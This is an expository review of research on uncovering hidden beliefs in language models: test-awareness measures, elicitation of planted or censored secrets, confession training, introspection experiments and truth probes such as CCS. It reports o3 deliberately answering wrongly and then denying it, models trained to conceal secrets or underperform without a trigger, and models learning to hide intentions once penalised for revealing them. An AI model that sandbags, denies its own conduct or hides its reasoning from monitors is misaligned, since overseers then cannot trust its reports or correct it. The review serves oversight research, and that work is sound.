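Together these checks are decent evidence that the measure tracks the belief, but the percentages themselves mean little. Suppose each translation has an independent chance $f$ of mentioning a test. The chance that at least one of 50 does so is

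$$1 - (1 - f)^{50},$$

which is 16% when $f$ is only 0.35%. If Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had taken 100 tokens, the same $f$ would have given 29%. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, it detected awareness less often than Claude stated it outright, probably because the statements took up a small part of very long responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

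The figures also do not show whether the awareness changed what Claude did. They suggest that the belief is more common in tests than in use ($q > p$ in the earlier formula for how far test results carry over), but Claude's error rates with the belief ($e_1$) and without it ($e_0$) could still be equal. The study by OpenAI and Apollo Research gives some reason to think they might differ. According to The Decoder, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed awareness of the test from a model's reasoning, and less common when they added it. The awareness in that study was written, but an unwritten suspicion could plausibly have a similar effect.

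### Unstated beliefs about rewards and users

In a smaller experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an unstated belief affected the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the translations of its activations referred to even numbers being rewarded.

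The researchers edited the translation to describe a penalty for even numbers, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference between them at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect. So Claude seems to have represented even numbers as rewarded and acted on this without saying so in its answer. But the result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected how often Claude gave even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to work on the publicly available version of the model.

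The belief about the reward was true, but early versions of Opus 4.6 may have acted on a false one. They sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the translated activations referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. They later found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, which would teach a model to make such guesses.

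The model may have acted on a hidden false belief about the user, but its activations could instead have represented only a plan to write in Russian. Either way, the user would notice the mistake at once, unlike a borrower who was refused a loan because of a model's false belief.

### Failing on purpose and denying it

Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a clearer case of dishonesty in 2025. They placed o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in a fictional evaluation where it had a reason not to score too well. The model deliberately gave wrong answers and later denied underperforming when asked. The Decoder describes one example from the study in which a model worked out all ten correct answers in its reasoning but submitted only five answers, two of which it had changed to wrong ones.

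The model wrote down the right answers in its chain of thought before giving wrong ones, so the researchers did not have to infer its beliefs from its activations. This makes the case unusually convincing, but the belief was hidden only from people who saw just the final answers, and an overseer who read the full chain of thought could have caught the model. A model would be harder to oversee if it denied underperforming and left no trace of its plan in its reasoning.

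The scenario was also artificial, and The Decoder reports that o3 frequently wrote that it suspected a test. o3 may have treated the situation partly as fiction. The case shows that a model can underperform and deny it, but gives little evidence of how often one would do so in real use.

### Bias, influence, belief and denial

These findings differ in how much they show about belief:

| Finding | What researchers have to show | Examples | What is still missing |
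|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | A detail changes the model's judgements | Dialect (Hofmann and colleagues, Törnberg, Kondapally and colleagues) | Whether the model's reasoning would mention the detail |
| Unreported influence | A detail changes the decision, and the reasoning omits it | Race and gender (Karvonen and Marks), religion (Arcuschin and colleagues), planted hints (Chen and colleagues) | Evidence that the same model represents a relevant claim as true |
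| Unstated belief | The model represents a claim as true and acts on it without stating it | Awareness of tests, the reward for even numbers (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | For awareness of tests, an effect on behaviour; for the reward, a result that others can easily reproduce |
| Denial | The model denies something it represents as true | o3's underperformance (Schoen and colleagues) | A case in which the written reasoning does not reveal the truth |

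In the strong form of the argument, overseers need to know what a system believes. Only unstated belief and denial clearly fit this form. An overseer can find a bias or an unreported influence by comparing decisions, and may be able to correct it without learning what the system believes.

The clearest examples of unstated belief and denial also involve beliefs that were true. Claude was being tested, its instructions did reward even numbers, and o3's beliefs about the answers were correct. None of these studies found a deployed system making a high-stakes decision because of a hidden false belief, as the lender's system does in the invented example. That example combines two things researchers have so far observed separately: unreported influences on decisions about people, and unstated beliefs in artificial tests.

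## What can be learned by questioning a system and watching its choices?

A lender that buys an AI system from another company usually cannot read its activations. Outside auditors of unreleased models generally cannot either, as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Both have to use black-box methods, which need only a system's inputs and outputs. Some of these methods infer a belief from the system's choices. Others, called elicitation methods, get the system to reveal the belief itself.

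### Does the stated probability explain the choice?

Suppose a medical system reports a 5% chance that a patient has a disease but recommends treatment anyway. Treating a sick patient does four times as much good as treating a healthy patient does harm. If $p$ is the chance of disease, treatment is worthwhile on average when

$$4p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 20\%.$$

So nobody who accepted these values and believed the 5% figure would recommend the treatment. The system may actually put the chance above 20%. It may instead value the treatment differently, since at 5% treatment is still worthwhile if the good is more than 19 times the harm. The recommendation could also be a fluke of sampling. An overseer cannot tell from one case which explanation is right.

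In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that doesn't require knowing the system's values. They ask the system for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer can influence the other, and repeat this for many cases whose true outcomes they know.

If the reported probability sums up everything the system knows about whether a patient is ill, then the decision should add nothing. Let $p$ be the reported probability, $a$ the chosen action and $\theta$ the truth, with $\theta = 1$ if the patient is ill. The first condition is

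$$\Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p, a) = \Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p).$$

For example, say the system reports a 5% chance of illness for each of 400 patients and 20 of them turn out to be ill, so its reports are right on average. It recommends treatment for 40 of them. If it knew no more than it reported, we would expect about 2 of the 20 ill patients to be in that group. If 12 are, then 30% of the patients it chose to treat were ill, compared with about 2% of the others. Its choices reflected information about who was ill that its reports left out. This holds whatever value it places on treatment.

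A system that reported random numbers and acted at random would also meet this condition, because neither its reports nor its actions would contain any information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that choices must shift consistently as the reported probability rises. Let $q_a(p)$ be the chance that the system chooses action $a$ when it reports $p$, and let $d_a$ be how much more valuable that action is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. Then for any two reports $p < p'$,

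$$\sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a \le \sum_a q_a(p')\, d_a.$$

When the only options are to treat or not to treat, this means the chance of treatment must not rise over one range of reports and fall over another. The researchers don't need to know the values $d_a$. A system fails if the inequality can be satisfied only by making all the values equal.

Yamin and colleagues prove that such a test can check only these two conditions. The system behaves exactly like some roughly rational agent who believes the reported probabilities if and only if both conditions hold. "Roughly rational" is meant loosely and includes agents who choose partly at random or tend to stick to a default.

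### How well current models do on the test

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort on four tasks of 200 cases each. The tasks involved heart disease, diabetes, and children with fever or unexplained crying. In each case, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained a program to predict who was ill from the reported probability, then gave it the model's decision too. Adding the decision reduced the program's error by an average of 15% for Llama but only 5% to 6% for the other models. Some of these averages are uncertain enough that the true reduction could be zero. The reduction was largest for heart disease (16%) and smallest for fever (2%). On the second condition, choices clearly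 shifted with the reported probability in nine combinations, and only Llama on fever clearly violated the condition.

So a strong model's stated probability is a good but incomplete summary of what guides its decisions. Smolin and Wilder reached a similar conclusion.

An incomplete summary isn't necessarily dishonest. A model that tends to round numbers may report a 5% risk for two patients, even though it represents one patient's risk as 3% and the other's as 7%. Its decisions would then contain information that its reports lack.

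Passing the test doesn't prove honesty either. A system that always reported half the probability it believed would meet both conditions, because the halved figures contain the same information as its beliefs and rise and fall with them. An overseer who compared the reports with outcomes would notice that they were too low, but could not tell whether the system was dishonest or mistaken. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out deliberate misreporting.

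They also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. If a patient has a 50% chance of having high blood pressure, and the risk of disease is 10% with it and 4% without it, the overall risk should be 7%. The models usually broke this rule by more than a simple statistical program did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A probability can therefore guide a model's decisions without fitting its other probabilities, which meets Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement but not their coherence requirement.

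To give the models an incentive to report their true beliefs, Yamin and colleagues said they would score the reported probabilities with a rule that makes doing so the best strategy. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this changed the answers about as much as asking again. Llama's answers changed far more, which is a reason to trust them less.

The test would miss the hidden belief in the invented lending example. That system predicts a 22% risk of default and refuses anyone above 20%, so its stated probability fully explains its decision, but the reason for the 22% stays hidden. The test also needs known outcomes, so the lender would have to run it on old loans.

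### Does the stated reason explain the choice?

To check the system's reasons, the lender could compare the factor that the system calls most important with the factor that best predicts its choices. One simple method is to ask the system to choose between many pairs of applicants and fit a formula to the results:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{A chosen over B}) = \sum_k w_k\,(x_{Ak} - x_{Bk}).$$

Here $x_{Ak}$ is applicant A's score on factor $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that the system's choices imply for that factor. Suppose the weights are 2 for the stability of the applicant's industry and 0.5 for credit history. If A is one point ahead of B on industry and two points ahead on credit history, industry adds 2 to the result and credit history adds 1. A system that chose A and gave credit history as its main reason would have named the wrong factor.

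In 2026, researchers compared stated and inferred reasons in this way, using artificial choices between two profiles. A formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted its later ones well, so the choices were far from random. But the factor the model named often differed from the one that best explained its choice. The mismatch remained when the researchers reordered the prompts or used other kinds of formula.

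This method doesn't require knowing outcomes, so the lender could apply it to refused applicants. But it covers only the factors that someone has put into the formula. It can also attribute a decision to the wrong factor when two are correlated, for instance if people in a declining industry also tend to have short credit histories. The model's own account might then be right even though the formula contradicts it. The lender could find out which is right by rerunning the decision with only the industry changed.

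### Planted secrets

Cywiński and colleagues studied whether better questioning can uncover a fact that a model uses but denies knowing. They trained three families of model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw or secret:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. The word did not appear in the training text, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.
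- Another follows an instruction written in a simple code, such as to reply in Polish, but refuses to reveal what the instruction was.
- The last gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. For example, they asked the advice model questions whose right answers depended on the user's gender. It did about as well as an ordinary model that had been told the gender outright.

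The researchers then questioned each model in several ways and gave the results to a smaller language model, the "auditor", which had to guess the secret. Writing the opening of the model's answer and having the model continue it worked best overall. Language models tend to continue text consistently, so a model is less likely to deny having a secret once its answer has begun as if to reveal the secret. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation also worked well, perhaps because it had learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. White-box methods also helped the auditor, but less.

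The advice model resembles a lending system that infers an applicant's ethnicity, uses it and denies knowing it. It also fits the definition of a hidden belief unusually well, although that doesn't settle whether a trained secret is a real belief. But the auditor had an advantage that the lender lacks, because Cywiński and colleagues told it what kind of secret to look for. For the advice model, the auditor only had to choose between two genders.

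### Censored models

Casademunt and colleagues studied the censored Qwen3 models rather than models with planted secrets. They generated 960 questions on 12 politically sensitive subjects and kept 90 that Qwen3-32B tended to answer badly, including questions about the Tiananmen protests. An uncensored American model supplied more than 1,500 relevant facts, and another American model checked them. They then counted how many of these facts a censored model stated and how many it contradicted.

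Most ways of questioning uncovered more facts than simply asking. Filling the conversation with earlier examples of truthful answers and having the model continue a piece of text outside the usual chat format both worked better than instructing it to be completely honest. Casademunt and colleagues also tried these two techniques on much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. Both techniques raised their scores considerably and reduced false statements and refusals.

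Having the model write the user's side of the conversation had worked well on planted secrets, but here it made the answers less honest than plain questions did. So a method that works on a model organism may still fail on a model that acquired its habits in commercial training.

It is also doubtful that the successful techniques work by encouraging honesty, because filling the conversation with ordinary exchanges unrelated to truthfulness helped too. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a long conversation may disrupt the censorship, which developers may have trained mainly on single questions. An overseer can still use such a technique, but it might not reveal a belief that the system leaves out for another reason.

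None of the techniques eliminated false answers. This is a bigger problem for an auditor than for the researchers, who had a list of facts to check against. An auditor who asks a question ten times and gets two conflicting accounts cannot tell from the answers alone which one the model believes. Some techniques also invite the model to write as an unbiased character. It then writes what such a character would say, which may differ from what the model itself represents as true.

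The 90 questions were also relatively favourable to the techniques, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that a model sometimes answered truthfully over those it always refused.

### Asking a model to judge its own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the Qwen3 models whether their earlier answers were false. When the researchers presented an answer as another system's work, the censored models judged it almost as well as the uncensored model did. This is better evidence of hidden knowledge than an occasional right answer, because the model identifies a specific false statement it made. But it shows what the model represents when judging the answer, which may differ from what it represented when writing it.

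The results were worse when the researchers asked a model directly whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate. The larger Qwen3 model wrongly confessed more often. The smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so its confessions were misleading. A lender that asked its system "Did you leave anything out?" after every refusal could have the same problem.

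### Training models to be candid

Developers can also try to make a model more honest by fine-tuning it. Casademunt and colleagues used training examples in which the model answers honestly despite instructions to deceive, and others in which it has just deceived someone and admits it when asked. None of the examples related to Chinese politics.

This training had its largest effect on the smaller Qwen3 model. Over ten answers to each question, the original model revealed 26% of the facts and the retrained one 73%. The training data contained none of those facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. The list of facts came from a different model, so the smaller Qwen3 may never have learned some of the other 27%, and we cannot conclude that it was still concealing them.

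But honesty training may not explain all of the improvement. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples also made the models more truthful, though less so, which again suggests that almost any further training can weaken censorship. However, when the researchers kept the same questions but used answers that DeepSeek had written, training made the model less honest.

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer, giving a full account of where it had or had not followed its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and its contents did not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that had cheated on a coding task lost no reward by admitting it. This separation is meant to avoid the result that Baker and colleagues reported, where penalising a model for revealing its intentions taught it to stop revealing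 them.

Joglekar and colleagues tested the model in situations unlike those in training, including ones that tempted it to cheat or deceive its overseers. The model often confessed when its main answer was dishonest or hid a failure. Training made these confessions only modestly more honest, partly because the model already confessed fairly often without it.

A confession is most useful when the model has clearly broken a rule and can tell that it has. The loan system's belief about a collapsing industry breaks no instruction, so an honest confession might not mention it. Someone or something still has to grade the confessions during training, so Friedl and colleagues' results on evaluation simulators apply to confessions as well as ordinary answers.

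### Can a model report its own states at all?

A model's honest answers help an overseer only if the model has access to the internal state the overseer wants to know about. A person can sincerely explain why she chose a house and still be wrong, and the same may be true of a language model.

Researchers cannot easily check a model's reports about its internal states because they rarely know what those states are. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by creating the states himself. In experiments he began at Anthropic in 2025, he recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In control trials, he added no pattern.

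When Lindsey injected the pattern for capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it seemed to notice a thought related to loudness or shouting. The Decoder's *language models can perceive some of their own internal states* reports that the model correctly identified only about 20% of the 50 concepts. In one failure, Lindsey injected the concept of an ocean, and the model replied that it noticed nothing unusual while describing oceans as calm.

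The low score may understate what models can do. In *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were on "hard mode" because nothing in Claude's training had prepared it for the task. But the article also reports that some versions of the model often claimed to notice thoughts when Lindsey had injected none, and that many of the extra details in Claude's reports were probably invented.

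In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it did not belong and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually apologised and called it a mistake. But when he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations beforehand, Claude accepted the word as its own and gave reasons for it. This suggests that Claude's reports about its intentions depend partly on its earlier activations, as introspection requires. It also shows that these reports can be false, since Claude never chose the word.

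### Why the results are disputed

An injection might make a model answer "yes" to all sorts of questions, including whether it notices a thought. It might also make the model more likely to write the injected word, even if it has noticed nothing. Lindsey injects nothing in his control trials, so they do not rule out either explanation. His main reply is that Claude sometimes reported an injection before the concept had influenced anything it wrote, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

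*Introspection or entropy?* tests the first explanation by checking whether injections also push open models towards "yes" on unrelated factual questions. It concludes that current open models do not meet two basic conditions for introspection. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports finding no case that met Lindsey's strict definition, despite trying many injection strengths and positions. It also cites a replication by Lederman and Mahowald in which other large open models could detect that something was unusual but could not identify what it was.

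In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept, even though its activations contained a clear signal of the injection. The signal faded in the last few layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI systems can introspect, the model reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model could also partly identify which of nine concepts Kulveit had injected. Its answers contained 1.05 bits of information about the concept, about a third of the $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits needed to identify it every time. A model's denial may therefore reflect how someone asked the question rather than what the model can detect.

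Some critics think this approach sets the bar too low. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that behaviour alone can never establish a strong claim of introspection, because a model may be matching patterns in the text. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They tested models on their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Models could appear to introspect on this task without meeting the stricter standard, because a model might infer a high temperature from its own erratic writing, as could anyone else who read it.

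This comparison with an outsider has a precedent in psychology. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to explain their own behaviour and asked observers to guess the explanations. The observers did as well as the people did, which suggested that the explanations did not come from special access to their own minds. *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson* argues that research on language models has left out this control.

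A lender could test its system's explanations quite cheaply by giving another model the same loan applications and asking why a lender might refuse them. It would then rerun the applications through its own system with altered details to find out what had actually caused each refusal. If the other model identified the causes as often as the lending system did, the lending system's explanations would be no better than the other model's guesses.

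Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) reviews a year of concept-injection research and repeats many of the experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy". He thinks other factors explain much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it. One complication is that models may deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves, regardless of what they can detect. Shiller does not claim to have settled the question, because outsiders cannot run these experiments on the most promising models, which belong to a few companies. But he thinks researchers at those companies now have to show that their models are different.

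The evidence is somewhat better for a more modest kind of self-knowledge. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report, finds that recent frontier models can assess how confident they are in their own knowledge and use that assessment to make decisions. This ability could help a clinic whose system decides when to refer a patient to a doctor, but it would not reveal why the system thinks the patient is ill.

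An overseer can often ask a model about the world instead of about itself. To answer "Did you refuse this loan because of the applicant's industry?", a lending system must identify what caused its decision, but to answer "How likely is this industry to collapse within two years?", it only has to use the same belief again. The lender can ask about each industry in a fresh conversation that mentions no applicant, and compare the answers with the pattern of refusals. This works only if someone thinks to ask about industries and the system answers honestly.

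## Can a probe read a belief from a model's activations?

Asking a lending system how likely an industry is to collapse reveals the system's belief only if it answers honestly. A probe avoids this problem because it uses the system's activations instead of its answer. But during training, the probe may learn to detect something other than belief.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents a statement as true. They collect a few thousand statements they can confidently label true or false, such as "The earth orbits the sun". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, since only that token's activations can reflect the whole statement.

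Each statement is now a list of $d$ numbers, $x_1, \dots, x_d$, where $d$ is often several thousand. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant $b$:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b.$$

If the score $s$ is above a threshold, the probe classifies the statement as true. Researchers often convert the score into a number between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.

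The simplest way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (2, 5) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The weights are then 1 and 4, and a new statement with activations (2, 4) scores $1 \times 2 + 4 \times 4 = 18$. A natural threshold is 13.5, the score of the point halfway between the two averages, (1.5, 3). The new statement scores above it, so the probe classifies the statement as true. A more common method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights step by step until $\sigma(s)$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

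Researchers then test the probe on statements it was not trained on. The probe labels a statement true if its score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer false statements are labeled true, but more true statements are missed. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

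A lender could train a probe like this on statements about industries whose fate it already knows, then apply it to "This industry will collapse within two years". But the probe learns to predict the labels, and many properties other than truth may fit those labels equally well. Levinstein and Herrmann list several in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and contains no negation". People must be able to label the training statements with certainty, so it's hard to find examples that rule out all of these properties.

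A probe that had learned "true and contains no negation" would fail on negated statements. The method that the two philosophers re-examined failed on such statements. It still performed poorly after they expanded its training data to include hundreds of negated statements on another subject and the test statements without their negations.

### Searching for truth without labels

Overseers most need a probe for questions whose answers nobody knows, where labels are least available. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question.

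For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one text that ended in "Yes" and another that ended in "No", and recorded the activations for both. The two texts differ in their last word as well as in which of them is true. To remove the effect of the last word, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then gave each text a number between 0 and 1, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training chose the weights that minimised the average of

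$$L = \underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The confidence term penalizes a probe that always gives 0.5, which would be perfectly consistent but useless.

If the probe gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the consistency term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ and the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 for both has terms of 0 and 0.25, for a total of 0.25. Training minimizes this total, so it favors the first probe. The first probe's final answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which is 0.85 and counts as "yes".

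The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because assigning 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" also gives a loss of 0.05. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made both possible answers come up equally often. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. This was early evidence that a probe could find the right answer in a model that gave the wrong one.

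### What CCS finds instead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. It can instead detect any yes-or-no property $h$ of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana, with $h = 1$ if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If the probe gives $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, its consistency term is $[h - h]^2 = 0$. Its confidence term is also 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0. The total loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible, whichever answer is true.

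The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it would, Farquhar and colleagues ended each prompt asking whether a film review was positive with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two other methods that use no labels then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted perfectly which word had been added. The model still represented whether the review was positive, but less prominently than the added word.

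In a more realistic version, the researchers chose Alice's opinion of the review at random and included it in the prompt, which described her as an expert whom everyone copies. The methods learned to predict Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods that don't use labels to have the same difficulty separating what a model knows from what a character in its text believes. For an overseer, this resembles the problem of the evaluation simulator, since a probe's output could reflect what the loan officer would think of an application.

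CCS also did badly on simple sentences and their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann found probes with a very low loss whose accuracy was only 50% to 57%. They add that a CCS probe's outputs are not degrees of belief. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 for a sentence and its negation give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards the extremes however unsure the model is. A lender could not use the probe to tell whether the system puts the risk of default at 15% or 22%.

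Some researchers now use CCS mainly to check how consistent a model's representations are. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) trained CCS probes on pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models and measured how far each probe contradicted itself. If a probe gives 0.85 to a statement and 0.88 to its opposite, the contradiction index is $0.85 \times 0.88 + 0.15 \times 0.12 \approx 0.77$. Scores of 0.92 and 0.14 give an index of about 0.20. Larger models had more consistent profiles. But a harmful statement usually differs from a safe one in tone as well as truth, so a consistent score may not reflect what the model believes.

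### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

Researchers can test a probe more directly on a model they have trained to give wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the mistake was to make the first digit of the sum one too high, so the model accepted 23 + 45 = 78 and rejected 68.

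The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would follow Bob's mistakes, and one that had learned to detect the truth would not. They measured success by the share of the gap that a probe recovered,

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{Alice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}},$$

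where the Alice and Bob values come from probes trained to predict the model's truthful and untruthful answers. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of texts like those in CCS, recovered 89% of the gap. When Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, it recovered 75%. On those hard questions the untruthful value averaged 0.53 and the truthful one 0.87, so 75% corresponds to an AUROC of just under 0.8. CCS recovered 54% in the same test, and only 15% when it learned from all the examples without labels, as its inventors had intended.

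Probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, it became harder to predict whether a probe's readings would match the truth or the model's output. These models were also unusual in that they still needed the truth available to answer correctly for Alice.

More recent work adapts the concealed-information test from forensic psychology, in which an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of the crime, such as the weapon, among plausible alternatives. If the suspect's body reacts more strongly to the true detail, he probably recognises it, even if he says nothing. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's activations, using multiple-choice questions.

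He first takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, he subtracts the average activations of the wrong options from the right option's activations. The average of these differences, $w$, is the "recognition direction". On a new question, option $j$ with activations $x_j$ gets the score $r_j = w \cdot x_j$, and the model seems to recognise the option with the highest score. For one model, ten known questions were enough to get good results.

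Dingeto told eight models to answer wrongly. The recognition score still picked out the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models did not know and 25% for guessing. It also reached 85% accuracy on a model trained to underperform unless it saw a certain trigger. So the score can help distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that does not know it.

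That distinction matters when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. In one experiment, a method that makes a model "unlearn" a subject lowered recognition from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. A second method, which blocks harmful output without removing the knowledge, left recognition at 90%. A little further training can sometimes restore the knowledge, so a low score does not prove that it is gone for good.

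Some evidence also suggests that models use what this direction represents. When Dingeto added the direction to the activations of a wrong option, Gemma 2 chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The effect is weak, since the model usually did not choose the altered option. Dingeto does not claim that the model needs this direction to choose its answers.

To flag hidden answers, he subtracts the score of the option the model chose from the highest score. If four options score 0.2, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and the model chooses the third, the difference is 1.1, which suggests the model recognises a better answer. He calibrated this measure on each model's original version, so an auditor would need a copy of the model from before it was altered. On two models that other researchers had altered to hide their abilities, the measure distinguished answers the model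 was hiding from answers it didn't know with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.85. Black-box measures did about as well, at 0.85 and 0.86, and combining them with the activation measure gave 0.93 and 0.90. The activations helped most when a model gave its wrong answer confidently.

### Forecasts that change when the reasoning does not

In these experiments the right answer was known. Forecasts are closer to the lender's situation, because nobody knows the answer when the system gives it. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts real events from news articles in its prompt. They trained probes to predict whether a forecast would turn out to be correct, combining activations from the whole text instead of using only the last token. The simplest of these probes averages the activations over all $N$ tokens before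 applying its weights:

$$f(X) = w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\right) + b.$$

Other versions learn which tokens to weight more heavily, or how activations vary together across the text.

The researchers removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would if the model had answered the same prompt again. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have seen no sign that the article mattered.

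The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 83.6% of the time across these removals and 489 tests in which the researchers added a misleading article. In the 107 cases where the reasoning did not change, the estimate and forecast still moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which overstates what it does. They could already see an article's influence by comparing the two forecasts, and the probe did not identify which article had caused a change. Leaving out an influence is also different from lying about it. The probe does add evidence that the model's internal estimate changed along with the forecast. For 81% of questions, the model relied on the false article and cited it, and for only 2.5% did it rely on the article without mentioning it.

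A second experiment helps explain why the reasoning can miss what matters. When the researchers made a larger forecasting model answer without reasoning first, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the test questions and stated almost the same confidence. Letting it reason before answering improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Much of the forecast was therefore settled before the model wrote any reasoning that an overseer could read.

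The probe also gave better confidence estimates than the smaller model did. When that model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right 70% of the time. On average, its stated confidence differed from its success rate by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the probe. But the probe was no better at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones, so its advantage was mostly that its numbers were closer to the success rates. Adjusting the model's stated confidence to match its past results might work about as well. Sarfati and colleagues made this adjustment on mathematics problems for a model trained to report its confidence, and the adjusted numbers were slightly more accurate than the probe's.

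### Would another model's activations do as well?

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly may be detecting only how hard the question is, which any similar model would also represent. *Masked by Consensus* tests this by comparing self-probes, which use the model's own activations, with peer probes, which use a different model's activations to predict whether the first model will be right.

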